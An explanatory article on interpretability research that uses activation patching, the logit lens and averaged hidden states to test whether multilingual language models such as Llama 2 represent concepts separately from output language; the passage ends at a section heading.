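# Activation patching across languages: separating what a language model says from the language it says it in

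## How copying internal states between prompts can separate meaning from language

In activation patching across languages, a researcher runs a multilingual language model on a prompt in one language, saves some of the numbers it computes, and copies them into a second run of the same model on a prompt in another language. The second run then continues from the altered numbers. If its answer changes in meaning, language or both, the change is evidence about what the copied numbers contained.

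A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it, and it writes whole answers by repeating that prediction. Many models learn mostly from English. English made up 89.7% of the training text for Llama 2, the Meta model family on which much of this research began, while German made up 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. Llama 2 can still translate from French into Chinese, and these percentages alone do not explain how.

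Any answer involves a choice of content and a choice of language. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, point out that the finished text shows both choices at once, so outputs alone cannot show where in the network either arises, or in what order. This leaves open whether the model represents a concept apart from any language, so that "cat" and French "chat" lead to the same internal representation of CAT, and where in its computation the model settles the output language.

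Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, give the first question a more exact form. Suppose the model's internal vector for a concept $C$ in a language $\ell$ is a sum,

$$z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell,$$

where $z_C$ depends only on the concept, $z_\ell$ depends only on the language, and the two lie in perpendicular subspaces. One could then exchange the language part and leave the concept part untouched. If concept and language are entangled, no such split exists, and any change to one is also a change to the other.

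### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Llama 2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 tokens in Llama 2). Each token then gets a starting vector, called an embedding: a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters, and 8,192 in the largest, which has 70 billion. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the small model and 80 in the large one. Each layer adds something to the vector at each token position:

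$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + a_i^{(j)}$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $a_i^{(j)}$ is what layer $j$ adds there. The layer computes $a_i^{(j)}$ from the previous layer's output vectors at positions 1 to $i$. It excludes later positions because the model has to predict the text that follows.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers pass results to one another through the stream, which does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream's value at one position after one layer is a hidden state, and most of the experiments copy hidden states.

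A layer has two parts: a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, and attention heads, which move information between positions. The heads run in parallel, and each takes information from the stream at one token and adds its own result to the stream at another. This matters for patching because when a model translates a word, the information about that word starts at the word's own position, but the answer comes from the last position in the prompt. Only attention heads can carry the information there, so in an early layer the hidden state at the last position may contain nothing about the word.

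After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by the unembedding matrix $U$, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, with each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit.

### The logit lens and the English words in the middle layers

Every hidden state has the same length, so a researcher can multiply an intermediate one by $U$, as if the network ended there. This method, called the logit lens, produces a next-token prediction for every layer.

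In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) decoded Llama 2's intermediate layers to look for a hidden working language. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and leaves the Chinese blank. The final layer correctly ranks 花 first, but intermediate layers decode to "flower", an English word that doesn't appear in the prompt. The team mostly analyzed Chinese because many Chinese words are single tokens in Llama 2, which makes their probabilities easy to read. Only 55% of the French words they chose, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian were single tokens. For the rest, they counted the tokens that could begin the word.

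In the 70-billion-parameter model, translation into Chinese went through three phases. Up to layer 40, the lens gave an almost uniform distribution over the vocabulary, with an entropy of about 14 bits compared with about 15 for a completely uniform one. From layer 41 to layer 70, the entropy was only 1 to 2 bits and the English word dominated. Chinese became dominant in the last ten layers. The smaller Llama 2 models showed the same pattern, as did a fill-in-the-blank task. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, however, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English from the start.

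The effect also appears in running text. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 the openings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. Between layers 17 and 31, the lens ranked the English translation of the next Chinese token above the token itself. The middle language is not always English. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese data, the internal states for English text were nearer to Chinese over a stretch of layers. BLOOM, whose training data was fairly balanced across languages, showed no clear middle language.

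Wendler and colleagues measured how much of each hidden state in Llama 2 points in directions that affect the immediate next-token scores. This share was low throughout the layers that decoded to English and rose only when the decoded tokens switched to Chinese, so most of the vector in the English layers represented something other than an English word. They interpret the middle layers as working in a "concept space" that lies closer to English tokens than to others, because of the training data, but is not itself English. They did not conclude that Llama 2 translates its input into English, works on it there, and translates the result back.

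### Why the logit lens is only correlational

The lens cannot settle the matter because it registers only the part of a hidden state that lines up with output tokens, and later layers may depend on the part perpendicular to them. The model also uses $U$ only at the end, so training does not push its intermediate states to be readable through $U$. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, therefore treats lens readings as a sign of what can be decoded from a state, not as direct causal evidence.

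How prominent English appears also depends on the method used to read the hidden states. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same hidden states. The plain logit lens gave the most weight to English. A tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer so that the reading better matches the final output, gave more weight to the task languages. So did a method that ignores output tokens and finds the language whose typical hidden states are nearest. Because the tuned lens is trained to match the final, non-English prediction, it may hide a real English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it. Bayazit and colleagues add that there is no ground truth for checking any of these methods. They also found that English competed less strongly with other languages in Aya-23 and Apertus, two more multilingual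 models, than in Llama 2.

Even a perfectly accurate reading of the hidden state would not show whether later layers use the English-like component or whether it is a by-product of training that affects nothing downstream. To find out, one has to change the hidden state and see what happens to the answer.

### Patching replaces a state, steering adds to it

Activation patching needs two prompts. The source prompt supplies a hidden state and the receiving prompt gets it. The researcher runs the model on the source prompt $S$ and saves the state at position $i'$ after layer $j$. The researcher then runs the model on the receiving prompt $R$, and when that run reaches layer $j$, overwrites the state at position $i$:

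$$h_i^{(j)}(R) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$$

The rest of the run proceeds normally. The later layers compute with the copied vector and the receiving prompt's own vectors at all the other positions. For an 80-token prompt in a 32-layer model, this changes one vector out of 2,560. Researchers usually repeat the procedure for each layer in turn.

The difference between the two prompts determines what a patch can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in a state from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark while holding the language fixed. To help find where the model stores the language of the prompt, the state can instead come from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, which changes only the language. Zeroing out a component, an older technique,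 doesn't allow this control because it disturbs everything that depends on the component, whether that is the landmark, the language or the fact that the sentence is about a place.

Steering is a different intervention. It leaves the existing hidden state in place and adds a vector to it:

$$h_i^{(j)}(R) \leftarrow h_i^{(j)}(R) + \alpha\,\delta^{(j)}$$

The vector $\delta^{(j)}$ is a direction, and $\alpha$ sets how far to move along it. A common way to compute such a vector comes from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). The method is to run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of hidden states from the other. Adding the resulting vector changed one model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer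 of the older model GPT-2 XL, produced wedding-related words in over 90% of continuations, compared with about 2% without it.

Replacing a state and steering it test different things. Replacement removes whatever the receiving prompt had stored at that position and layer, so the answer depends on what the source state can supply instead. Steering leaves the prompt's own information in place and tests whether one direction is enough to change the outcome. For example, Wu and colleagues use directions from English words to alter text in other languages.

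### Four possible answers to one patched prompt

The central design, from Dumas and colleagues, uses two translation prompts that share only their format. The model has to translate the word for BOOK from German into Italian in the source prompt, and the word for LEMON from French into Chinese in the receiving prompt. Each prompt opens with five example translations, from which the model has to infer the languages. After the patch, the model can express either concept in either output language.

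| Answer | Concept | Output language | What it would indicate about the copied state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 柠檬 | LEMON | Chinese | It supplied neither the concept nor the language, or later layers restored both |
| "limone" | LEMON | Italian | It supplied the language without the concept |
| "libro" | BOOK | Italian | It supplied both, together or separately |
| 书 | BOOK | Chinese | It supplied the concept without the language |

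To score each outcome, the researchers add up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin a suitable word. They take the words from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, so "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" all count as French for SHOP. They also discard any pair of concepts whose words share a first token, because that token would count toward two outcomes. The four probabilities need not add up to one, and all four are low if a patch disrupts the prompt.

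"Limone" is informative because neither prompt calls for LEMON in Italian. The model must have combined a language from one run with a concept from the other, which requires the two to be separable at that point in the computation. The same reasoning applies to 书, which is more direct evidence on whether concepts are independent of language, because the copied state supplies the meaning and the prompt that receives it determines the language of the output. However, the copied state might hold the German word "Buch" rather than a language-free BOOK, and later layers might then translate it into Chinese. Ruling this out takes a further experiment, in which the researchers average the states for one concept over several languages.

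The model would output "libro" whether the state held BOOK and "answer in Italian" as two separate items or held a single fused representation of the Italian word, so this output alone doesn't show which is true.

An unchanged answer of 柠檬 is ambiguous too, so Dumas and colleagues ran a check. They took states from source prompts that paired random words in random languages, which left no translation task to infer. Patching these states into the early layers at the last position did not harm the Chinese answer, so the early state evidently held nothing specific to the translation. But when the researchers also changed the punctuation and shuffled the characters of the source prompt, the correct answer became very unlikely. The early state seems to carry a marker for where the answer should go.

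When the researchers patched the last position at successively higher layers, the answer changed from 柠檬 (Chinese for "lemon") to "limone" (Italian for "lemon") and then to "libro" (Italian for "book"). The answer 书 (Chinese for "book") appeared only when they patched at the word to be translated.

### What a successful patch leaves open

A successful patch shows that a state is sufficient to change the output when placed at that position and layer. It does not show that the model computes the concept, or chooses the language, at that layer, because a hidden state from layer 12, for example, carries the results of every layer before it.

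A successful patch can leave earlier steps of a computation undetected. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Copying the neuron's output into a run on unrelated words is enough to produce "Prize", so a researcher who looked only at that patch would miss the attention head, which the circuit also needs. Similarly, if a patch between translation prompts transfers Italian as the output language at some layer, the state there already contains the instruction to use Italian. The model may have inferred that instruction from the worked examples several layers earlier, at another position.

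Showing that a state is sufficient to produce an answer does not show that it is necessary. To test necessity, a researcher has to damage the state in a run that works and see whether the answer gets worse. The two tests can disagree. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one brings it back, but damaging one has no effect. If the behaviour needs both, damaging either one disrupts it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. Real models have such redundancy. When researchers disable some attention heads, others partly compensate, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the replacements made up about 70% of the loss. So an answer of "libro" does not show that LEMON is absent from the patched run. The information may still be present at other positions but outweighed by a stronger signal.

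Failed patches also need careful interpretation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that a patch may fail because the copied state is incompatible with its new context, or because the behaviour depends on information spread over more than one vector. It recommends combining patches with ablation, with patches along single paths between components, and with control patches that copy unrelated states. The controls matter especially across languages because, as Qian and Scherrer observe, a patch from a good translation into a bad one can help by supplying the right content or merely by signalling which language to write in.

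Patching only part of a hidden state carries an additional risk, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) examines. The patch can change the output as intended even though the model does not use the chosen direction to represent the concept. That direction may combine two unrelated ones, one that differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers, and another that produces the effect. Copying the entire hidden state avoids having to choose a direction, but it does not show which part of the state mattered.

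Plotting probabilities layer by layer can mislead because they depend exponentially on logits. The same increase of 2 in a word's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A sudden jump from Chinese to Italian at one layer may reflect a signal that has been building gradually over several. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to track the difference between the logits of competing answers, which is closer to the sums that the model computes.

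They also warn that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompt tested. Dumas and colleagues used translation prompts, mostly for simple nouns that are easy to picture. Their prompts did not include words like German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no single equivalent in most languages.

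## Patching one layer at a time: the language changes before the concept

Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) first ran the BOOK and LEMON experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, a workshop paper the group later expanded into *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They wanted to know at which layer the output language reaches the last position, at which layer the concept does, and whether one can change without the other. They replaced the last-position state at one layer at a time, from layer 0 to layer 31, and recorded the answer each time.

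### The prompts and the score

A source prompt has five worked examples followed by the word to translate:

```
Deutsch: "Dorf" - Italiano: "villaggio"
...
Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "
```

The prompt contains no instruction to translate. Its last position is an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to begin the answer. The receiving prompt has the same layout with French and Chinese words. The two prompts can differ in length, but the final quotation mark has the same role in both, so it is a sensible place to move a state from one to the other.

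The concepts came from a list of 200 basic English words for things that are easy to picture. A program formed all combinations of source and receiving words, shuffled them and kept the first 200 pairs that passed its filters. These pairs contained only 41 source concepts and 38 receiving concepts, so each appeared about five times on average. Dumas and colleagues computed their 95% confidence intervals over the 200 pairs, which probably understates how much the result could shift with another set of nouns.

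The score for a concept $C$ in a language $\ell$ is

$$P(C^\ell) = \sum_{t \,\in\, w(C^\ell)} P(t \mid \text{prompt}),$$

where $w(C^\ell)$ is the set of tokens that can begin a word for $C$ in $\ell$. The French for CLOUD is "nuage", which Llama 2 begins with the token "nu", so the probability of "nu" counts. The German set for CAT covers both "Katze" and "Kater". In their earlier logit-lens work, Wendler and colleagues had relied on translations from GPT-4, which missed many valid alternatives. That gap would matter more in a patching experiment. If the probability of one expected word fell, the patch might have broken the translation, or it might only have moved the model to a synonym.

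The rule against shared first tokens would exclude BOOK and LEMON if the model began both "libro" and "limone" with a token "li". The group applied the rule to every set of tokens it tracked. One set covered English words for either concept, which would show whether the model fell back on English after a patch. A first token does not determine the rest of the word, however. "Nu" could also begin "nuance", so the score is only an upper limit on the probability that the model writes one of the listed translations.

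### Three bands of layers

When the researchers replaced the state at any layer from 0 to 11, the model still wrote LEMON in Chinese, as it did without the patch. From layer 12 to about layer 16 it wrote LEMON in Italian, and after that it wrote BOOK in Italian. The change from LEMON to BOOK has no sharp boundary. Dumas and colleagues include layer 16 in both ranges, and they estimate that information about the concept enters the last position over layers 16 to 20. English was not the leading answer in any range, and BOOK in Chinese did not appear at all.

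To see what this sequence implies, suppose that attention heads bring the output language to the last position at layer $a$ and the concept at layer $b$. A patch after layer $j$ gives the last position whatever the source run had collected by then. The remaining layers can still fetch anything missing from the receiving prompt, because its other positions are intact. If the language arrives first, so that $a < b$, the answers should be

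$$
\text{answer}(j) =
\begin{cases}
\text{LEMON in Chinese} & j < a\\
\text{LEMON in Italian} & a \le j < b\\
\text{BOOK in Italian} & j \ge b
\end{cases}
$$

If the concept changed before the language, patching in the middle band would produce BOOK in Chinese. If both changed together, there would be no middle band, and the answer would change directly from 柠檬 to "libro". The early and late bands look the same in every case, so the evidence for the order comes from the few layers between them.

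The results at those layers also show that the model does not go back to the prompt for the output language. After a patch at layer 14, the receiving prompt still contains five French-to-Chinese examples and a label for Chinese just before the final quotation mark. Attention heads in the remaining 17 layers could carry that information to the last position, yet the answer comes out in Italian. Dumas and colleagues suggest that by layer 12 the model has placed a function vector at the last position, which specifies the task for later layers. The patch would then replace "write in Chinese" with "write in Italian". The sweep is consistent with such a vector but does not isolate one, because every patch moves the whole state.

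The experiment resembles earlier work by Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, on prompts that combine a text with a request for something in it, such as a short story and a question about it. They took the last-position state from a prompt that asked for the city and inserted it into a run on a different story, about Bob in Paris. When they patched the middle layers, the model answered "Paris", applying the source prompt's question to the receiving prompt's story. In Pythia-2.8b, patches before layer 13 changed nothing, and patches after layer 27 produced the source prompt's own answer. At layers 15 and 16, the model gave the mixed answer as accurately as it answered unpatched prompts.

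Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. In 98 of the 106 combinations where the model could reliably do the task, the mixed answer reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gave the correct answer. In the translation experiment, the output language corresponds to the question and the word to translate corresponds to the story. The order that Dumas and colleagues found may therefore have less to do with languages than with how models treat a request and the material it applies to. Other tasks need their own tests. For factual recall, *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) used last-position patches from English prompts to investigate where language plays a role.

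Variengien and Winsor also give a reason to doubt that a sharp boundary shows where a computation happens. In Pythia-2.8b, the accuracy of the mixed answer jumped from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15, but they doubt that one layer could turn the words of a question into a usable request. They think most of this work happens earlier, at the positions of the question itself, and that the jump marks where attention brings the result to the last position. The same may be true of layer 12 in Llama 2.

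Even if layers divide cleanly by role, the components within them may not. Variengien and Winsor found that, in the later layers of Pythia-2.8b, which attention heads retrieved the answer depended on superficial details of the prompt. One head contributed strongly when the city was Cusco but not for any of the other cities.

### What the last position holds before layer 12

The early band has two possible explanations. The last-position state may contain nothing about the translation before layer 12, or it may contain something that later layers replace. Dumas and colleagues investigated this using source prompts that shared less and less with the receiving prompt. The table shows how each affected the correct answer, LEMON in Chinese.

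| Source prompt | What it shares with the receiving prompt | Effect on the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random words in random languages, in the usual layout | Layout and quotation marks | No loss at layers 0–11 |
| Only a label and an opening quotation mark | The final quotation mark | Probability falls from layer 4 onwards |
| Random words, with "@" in place of every quotation mark | Layout | Loss in the earliest layers, little at layers 5–11 |
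| The "@" prompt with its characters shuffled | Almost nothing | Very low probability, though not zero |

Dumas and colleagues conclude from the random prompts that, before layer 12, the last position holds nothing specific to the translation. The test shows only that the model did not need such information there, because later layers might have restored what the patch removed.

The middle two rows of the table suggest what the early state does contain. The nearly empty prompt ends in the right symbol but has no examples to show what the symbol is for, and its states work only in the first few layers. The "@" prompt has examples but ends in the wrong symbol, and its states work only from about layer 5. Dumas and colleagues infer that the last position at first mainly represents the quotation mark itself, and that around layer 4 or 5 it comes to hold a more general marker, roughly "the answer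 goes here", which is similar whichever symbol the prompt uses. Shuffling the characters removes the layout as well, which leaves little to indicate that a translation should follow.

These controls also show that patching the early layers leaves the answer unchanged only if the source prompt has a compatible layout. If the group had taken its states from ordinary prose, early patches might have ruined the translation, and a researcher could have mistaken the damage for evidence that the language was already present in those layers.

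### Reading the concept out in a neutral prompt

The later boundary needed a different check because the sweep alone cannot distinguish a source state that does not yet contain BOOK at layer 14 from one that contains it weakly. If BOOK were present but weak, the model might still write "limone", because the remaining layers would also bring in a stronger LEMON signal from the receiving prompt.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, provide a way to remove the competition. They insert a hidden state into a prompt designed to make the model put that state's content into words. One such prompt consists of items that repeat, with the hidden state placed where the next item should be. In tests on four models, from layer 10 upwards, this method predicted the model's eventual next token better than the logit lens or the tuned lens.

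Dumas and colleagues used a repetition prompt with the lines "king king", "1135 1135" and "hello hello", followed by a question mark. They replaced the state at the end of this prompt with last-position states from 38 German-to-Italian prompts. The repetition prompt has no LEMON to compete with BOOK and no examples that call for Chinese, yet the Italian word for the source concept still became readable only from layer 16, which agrees with the sweep. Competition from LEMON alone therefore does not explain why BOOK appears late.

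Even a successful readout doesn't show whether the state holds a finished Italian word or a concept and a language separately. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after a patch can add information, although they can't get any more from the source prompt.

### A smaller middle band in other models

Dumas and colleagues repeated the sweep on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Llama 2 70B. In the first three, the probability of LEMON in Italian peaked lower than in the small Llama 2. They take this as a hint that these three models compute the output language and the concept in layers that overlap more.

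The two arrival layers, $a$ and $b$, would be closer together, or the two kinds of information would arrive gradually and overlap. Averaging could also lower the peak. If the middle band covered only a layer or two and its location varied between prompt pairs, the mean over 200 pairs would show a low hump even where individual pairs had a clear band. Either way, the evidence that the model determines the language before the concept, in separate stretches of layers, comes mainly from Llama 2.

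A smaller band is weaker evidence about the form of the representation, because the language and the concept can arrive at the same layer and still be independent. The sweep can show that they are separable if they arrive at different layers, but a shared layer doesn't settle the question.

Results from Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B, fit this distinction. *Decomposing the activations of Large Language Models* (Sándor, 2025), a student project at ELTE, a university in Budapest, repeated the sweep on this model with a French-to-Russian receiving prompt. The same three answers appeared in the same order, with Russian in place of Chinese, so the order does not depend on Chinese characters.

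Sándor then averaged last-position states from prompts that translated different concepts into the same language, which should average out the concepts and leave the language. Subtracting one language's average from the state and adding another's changed the language of the answer. Sándor could also change the language and the concept in the same run by adding a vector for each, which is hard to explain if the two are inseparable. But Sándor found no clear, distinct subspaces that held the language vectors and the concept vectors. The data covered only 123 concepts and 13 languages, too few to settle the matter. For now, the results support the idea that language and concept behave like separate terms in a sum, but not the stricter idea that they occupy perpendicular subspaces.

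### Two explanations that fit the sweep

Dumas and colleagues were left with two hypotheses about how Llama 2 translates.

Under H1, the model represents concept and language independently. It determines the output language from the examples, then identifies the concept, and in its last layers turns the concept into the first token of a word in that language.

Under H2, every concept is bound to a language. The model again computes the output language first. It then identifies the input language and word, and maps that word to its translation using a mechanism specific to the language pair.

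H1 requires one set of components for each output language, to express concepts in it, while H2 requires one for each ordered pair of languages. For 13 languages, that is 13 sets under H1 and 156 under H2. H1 needs fewer sets, but that is not evidence that the model learned that solution.

Both hypotheses explain the output "limone". After a patch in the middle band, the last position contains an instruction to use Italian, but the later layers still have to retrieve the meaning from the French word "citron". Under H1, they retrieve the concept LEMON and express it in Italian, while under H2, they retrieve "citron" as a French word and translate it using a French-to-Italian mechanism. The output "libro" doesn't distinguish the hypotheses either, because a late patch transfers both the language and the concept.

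Middle-band patches in the sweep led the model to combine French input with Italian output, a pairing that neither prompt contained. This is evidence against a cruder kind of entanglement, in which the model stores "German to Italian" as a single instruction. If it did, the patch would have imposed German-to-Italian translation on a French word, and the results would probably have been poor. For this reason, H2 includes the claim that the model determines the output language before it identifies the input language.

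To choose between H1 and H2, the group needed a state for BOOK that did not belong to any one language, so it averaged states for BOOK from several languages.

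## Averaging a concept over several languages

The claim that a model represents BOOK independently of language can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

Hidden states are *interchangeable* if a state for BOOK from a German prompt can stand in for one from a French prompt, so that the later layers use it and the model still writes the right word. They are *identical* if they become the same vector once one subtracts a part that depends only on the language:

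$$z_{C^a} - z_a = z_{C^b} - z_b = z_C$$

for every concept $C$ and every pair of languages $a$ and $b$. The shared form is *neutral* if it favours no language, so that $z_C$ is no closer to English than to Chinese.

Identical states are interchangeable, provided that later layers still work with an unfamiliar language part. But interchangeable states need not be identical. Under H2, later layers have separate mechanisms for German and French states and could arrive at 书 from both. States can also be identical and interchangeable without being language-neutral. If a model turned every word into its English translation by layer 10, the shared form would be English. "Closer to English" can mean that a state lies among the typical states of English or that it decodes to English words. Bayazit and colleagues point out that a state can lie among the typical states of one language without decoding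 to that language's words.

### Patching at the word to be translated

Because patches at the last position never produced BOOK in Chinese, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated, which is "Buch" in the source prompt and "citron" in the receiving prompt. If a word has several tokens, only the last one can hold information about the whole word, since a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The source prompt now stops after "Buch", although its five worked examples are still translations from German into Italian.

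At this position, the researchers replaced the states at layer $j$ and at every later layer:

$$h_{w}^{(\alpha)}(R) \leftarrow h_{w'}^{(\alpha)}(S), \qquad \alpha = j, \dots, 31,$$

where $w'$ and $w$ are the positions of the two words. They did this because the concept seems to reach the last position over several layers, roughly 16 to 20. After a patch at layer 15 alone, the next layers would have mixed the copied state with information from the receiving prompt, and a head at layer 20 would have read the mixture.

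The patch does not change the last position, so by about layer 12 that position contains the receiving prompt's instruction to write Chinese. A few layers later, attention heads retrieve BOOK from the position of the word to be translated, and the model should then write 书. H1 (language-free concepts) and H2 (a separate mechanism for each language pair) both predict this, so a failure would have been evidence against both.

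Dumas and colleagues found that the model gave BOOK in Chinese a very high probability when the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15. From layer 16 onwards, the model wrote LEMON in Chinese. The results for layers 0 to 15 are weaker evidence than sixteen independent successes would be, because attention heads that read the word at layers 16 to 20 get the same source states whether the patch began at layer 0 or at layer 15. The drop at layer 16 is more informative because it agrees with the earlier sweep about when the concept moves to the last position.

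So the German and French states are interchangeable for this task, not just similar. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of patch between small models that had each learned a single language. They took the state for a country's name from an English model and put it into a German model that was completing a sentence about a different country's capital. They counted a success whenever the probability of the source country's capital rose, even if the answer stayed the same. Random vectors succeeded about half the time, and raw English states did worse. When they first rotated the English states, using a rotation fitted on translated sentences, the success rate was 85%, compared with 98% for states from the German model itself. Across five receiving languages, the rates were 66–85% for rotated states and 76–98% for a model's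 own states.

The separate models had therefore arranged their concepts similarly but along different axes. In a multilingual model, the patch from "Buch" to "citron" works without rotation, so the model's languages must share at least some axes.

### What averaging should do under each hypothesis

To distinguish H1 from H2, Dumas and colleagues wrote $k$ source prompts about the same concept in different languages and averaged the states at the word, layer by layer. They put this mean patch into the receiving prompt:

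$$h_{w}^{(\alpha)}(R) \leftarrow \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_{w_i}^{(\alpha)}(S_i), \qquad \alpha = j, \dots, 31.$$

Under H1, each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part. The concept part is the same in all of them, so it comes through the average unchanged:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}.$$

Under H1, averaging blends only the language parts and leaves the shared $z_C$ intact. Under H2, there is no common $z_C$ to factor out of the sum, so the mean may not correspond to any concept. The model would also have trouble selecting between, for example, its German-to-Chinese and Dutch-to-Chinese mechanisms. Dumas and colleagues therefore expected the probability of 书 to stay high under H1 and fall under H2.

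Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show the difference. Let the first coordinate represent the concept and the second the language. BOOK is $(3, 0)$ and LEMON is $(-3, 0)$, while German adds $(0, 4)$ and Russian adds $(0, -2)$. "Buch" is then $(3, 4)$, Russian "книга" is $(3, -2)$, and their mean is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(3, 4) + (3, -2)\right] = (3, 1).$$

The mean's concept coordinate is still 3, but its length is 3.2, compared with 5 for "Buch" and 3.6 for "книга". In their averaging experiments, Qian and Scherrer stretch the mean back to the usual length so that a failed patch cannot be due to a short vector. Length probably matters less for the patch at the word. Llama 2 rescales each state to a standard size before a layer processes it, and the patch overwrites all the later states at that position, so the heads' output depends mostly on direction. Averaging brings the direction closer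 to the concept. The concept coordinate is 60% of the length of "Buch", 83% of the length of "книга" and 95% of the length of the mean. Under H1, the mean could therefore work better than a single state.

Now suppose that the model binds concepts to languages by reversing the sign of the first coordinate in Russian. "Книга" becomes $(-3, -2)$ and "лимон", the Russian for "lemon", becomes $(3, -2)$, while the German states stay the same. A later layer can still identify the concept from any single state by combining the first coordinate with the language coordinate. But the mean over the two languages is $(0, 1)$ for both BOOK and LEMON, so averaging erases the information that distinguishes them.

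### Five language pairs compared with five contexts

In the experiment, Dumas and colleagues used five source prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as the output languages. The receiving prompt again translated from French into Chinese. The probability of the right Chinese word rose above the level for a single German-to-Italian source, over the same range of starting layers.

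To test whether averaging helped merely by smoothing out the quirks of individual prompts, the researchers averaged five German-to-Italian prompts that asked for the same word but had different worked examples. This did not raise the probability, so the gain depended on using several language pairs. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the model maps a word to the right concept more successfully in some languages than in others. If so, averaging over languages can strengthen the correct signal, whereas more prompts with the same German word add no new information about the concept.

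The same gain appears in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, the mean patch gave evidence of independence where the layer-by-layer sweep gave little.

The gain is harder to interpret because Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the output language the researchers measured. A fifth of the mean therefore came from a run whose prompt already contained the answer, whereas the single German source did not contain it.

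In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version on EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on European languages. Their mean left out English and both languages of the receiving prompt. For a French-to-English receiving prompt, this left 42 source pairs from Spanish, Chinese, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese. They also required the model to write the whole word correctly, whereas Dumas and colleagues scored only the first token.

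As a baseline, Körner and colleagues had EuroLLM translate the source concept normally, between the receiving prompt's two languages. For most language pairs, the patched model was about as accurate or better, so the result doesn't depend on including the output language in the mean. The evidence is slightly weaker for Chinese output, because Cantonese stayed in the mean and shares many written words with Mandarin. The patch also worked with English output in Apertus 8B and OLMo-2 7B. It was less successful in OLMo-2, whose training text was English but probably included other languages by accident.

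### From one word to a whole definition

A model might produce the right word from a state that holds little more than a link to that word, so Dumas and colleagues tested whether an averaged state could support a longer text. Their receiving prompt lists words with definitions in the same language and ends with a word still to be defined. They replaced the states at the last token of that word, at all layers, with a mean for another concept. The source states came either from translation prompts or from definition prompts in other languages. The model then wrote a definition, and its attention heads could attend to the patched word at each new token.

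To score the results, the researchers used a separate multilingual model that turns a sentence into a vector, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. They compared the embedding of each generated definition with the mean embedding of the concept's definitions in BabelNet. They also measured its similarity to definitions of other concepts, to give a sense of the scale. They had four baselines:

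| Baseline | Text that the researchers scored |
| --- | --- |
| Reference | A random BabelNet definition of the concept, compared with the mean of the others |
| Ordinary prompt | The model's definition of the source concept, given as a word in the receiving prompt's language |
| Foreign word | The model's definition when the prompt contains the word in one of the source languages |
| Repeated word | The word itself, with no definition |

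In Llama 2 7B, patched states produced definitions in English, Chinese and French that scored about as well as, or better than, those from ordinary prompts. Averaging states over several languages worked slightly better than using states from one language. States from translation prompts and definition prompts gave comparable results, which suggests that the model represents a noun in much the same way for both tasks. Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same trends.

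These results extend the evidence from a first token to a full sentence, but the score is coarse. A description of a lemon that would fit a lime equally well could still be close to the reference. The French test with translation prompts is a weak test of averaging over languages, because it averaged over prompts that had different output languages but all started from the English word. The other French test did combine states from different languages, using definition prompts in Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish.

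### Would bound representations fail?

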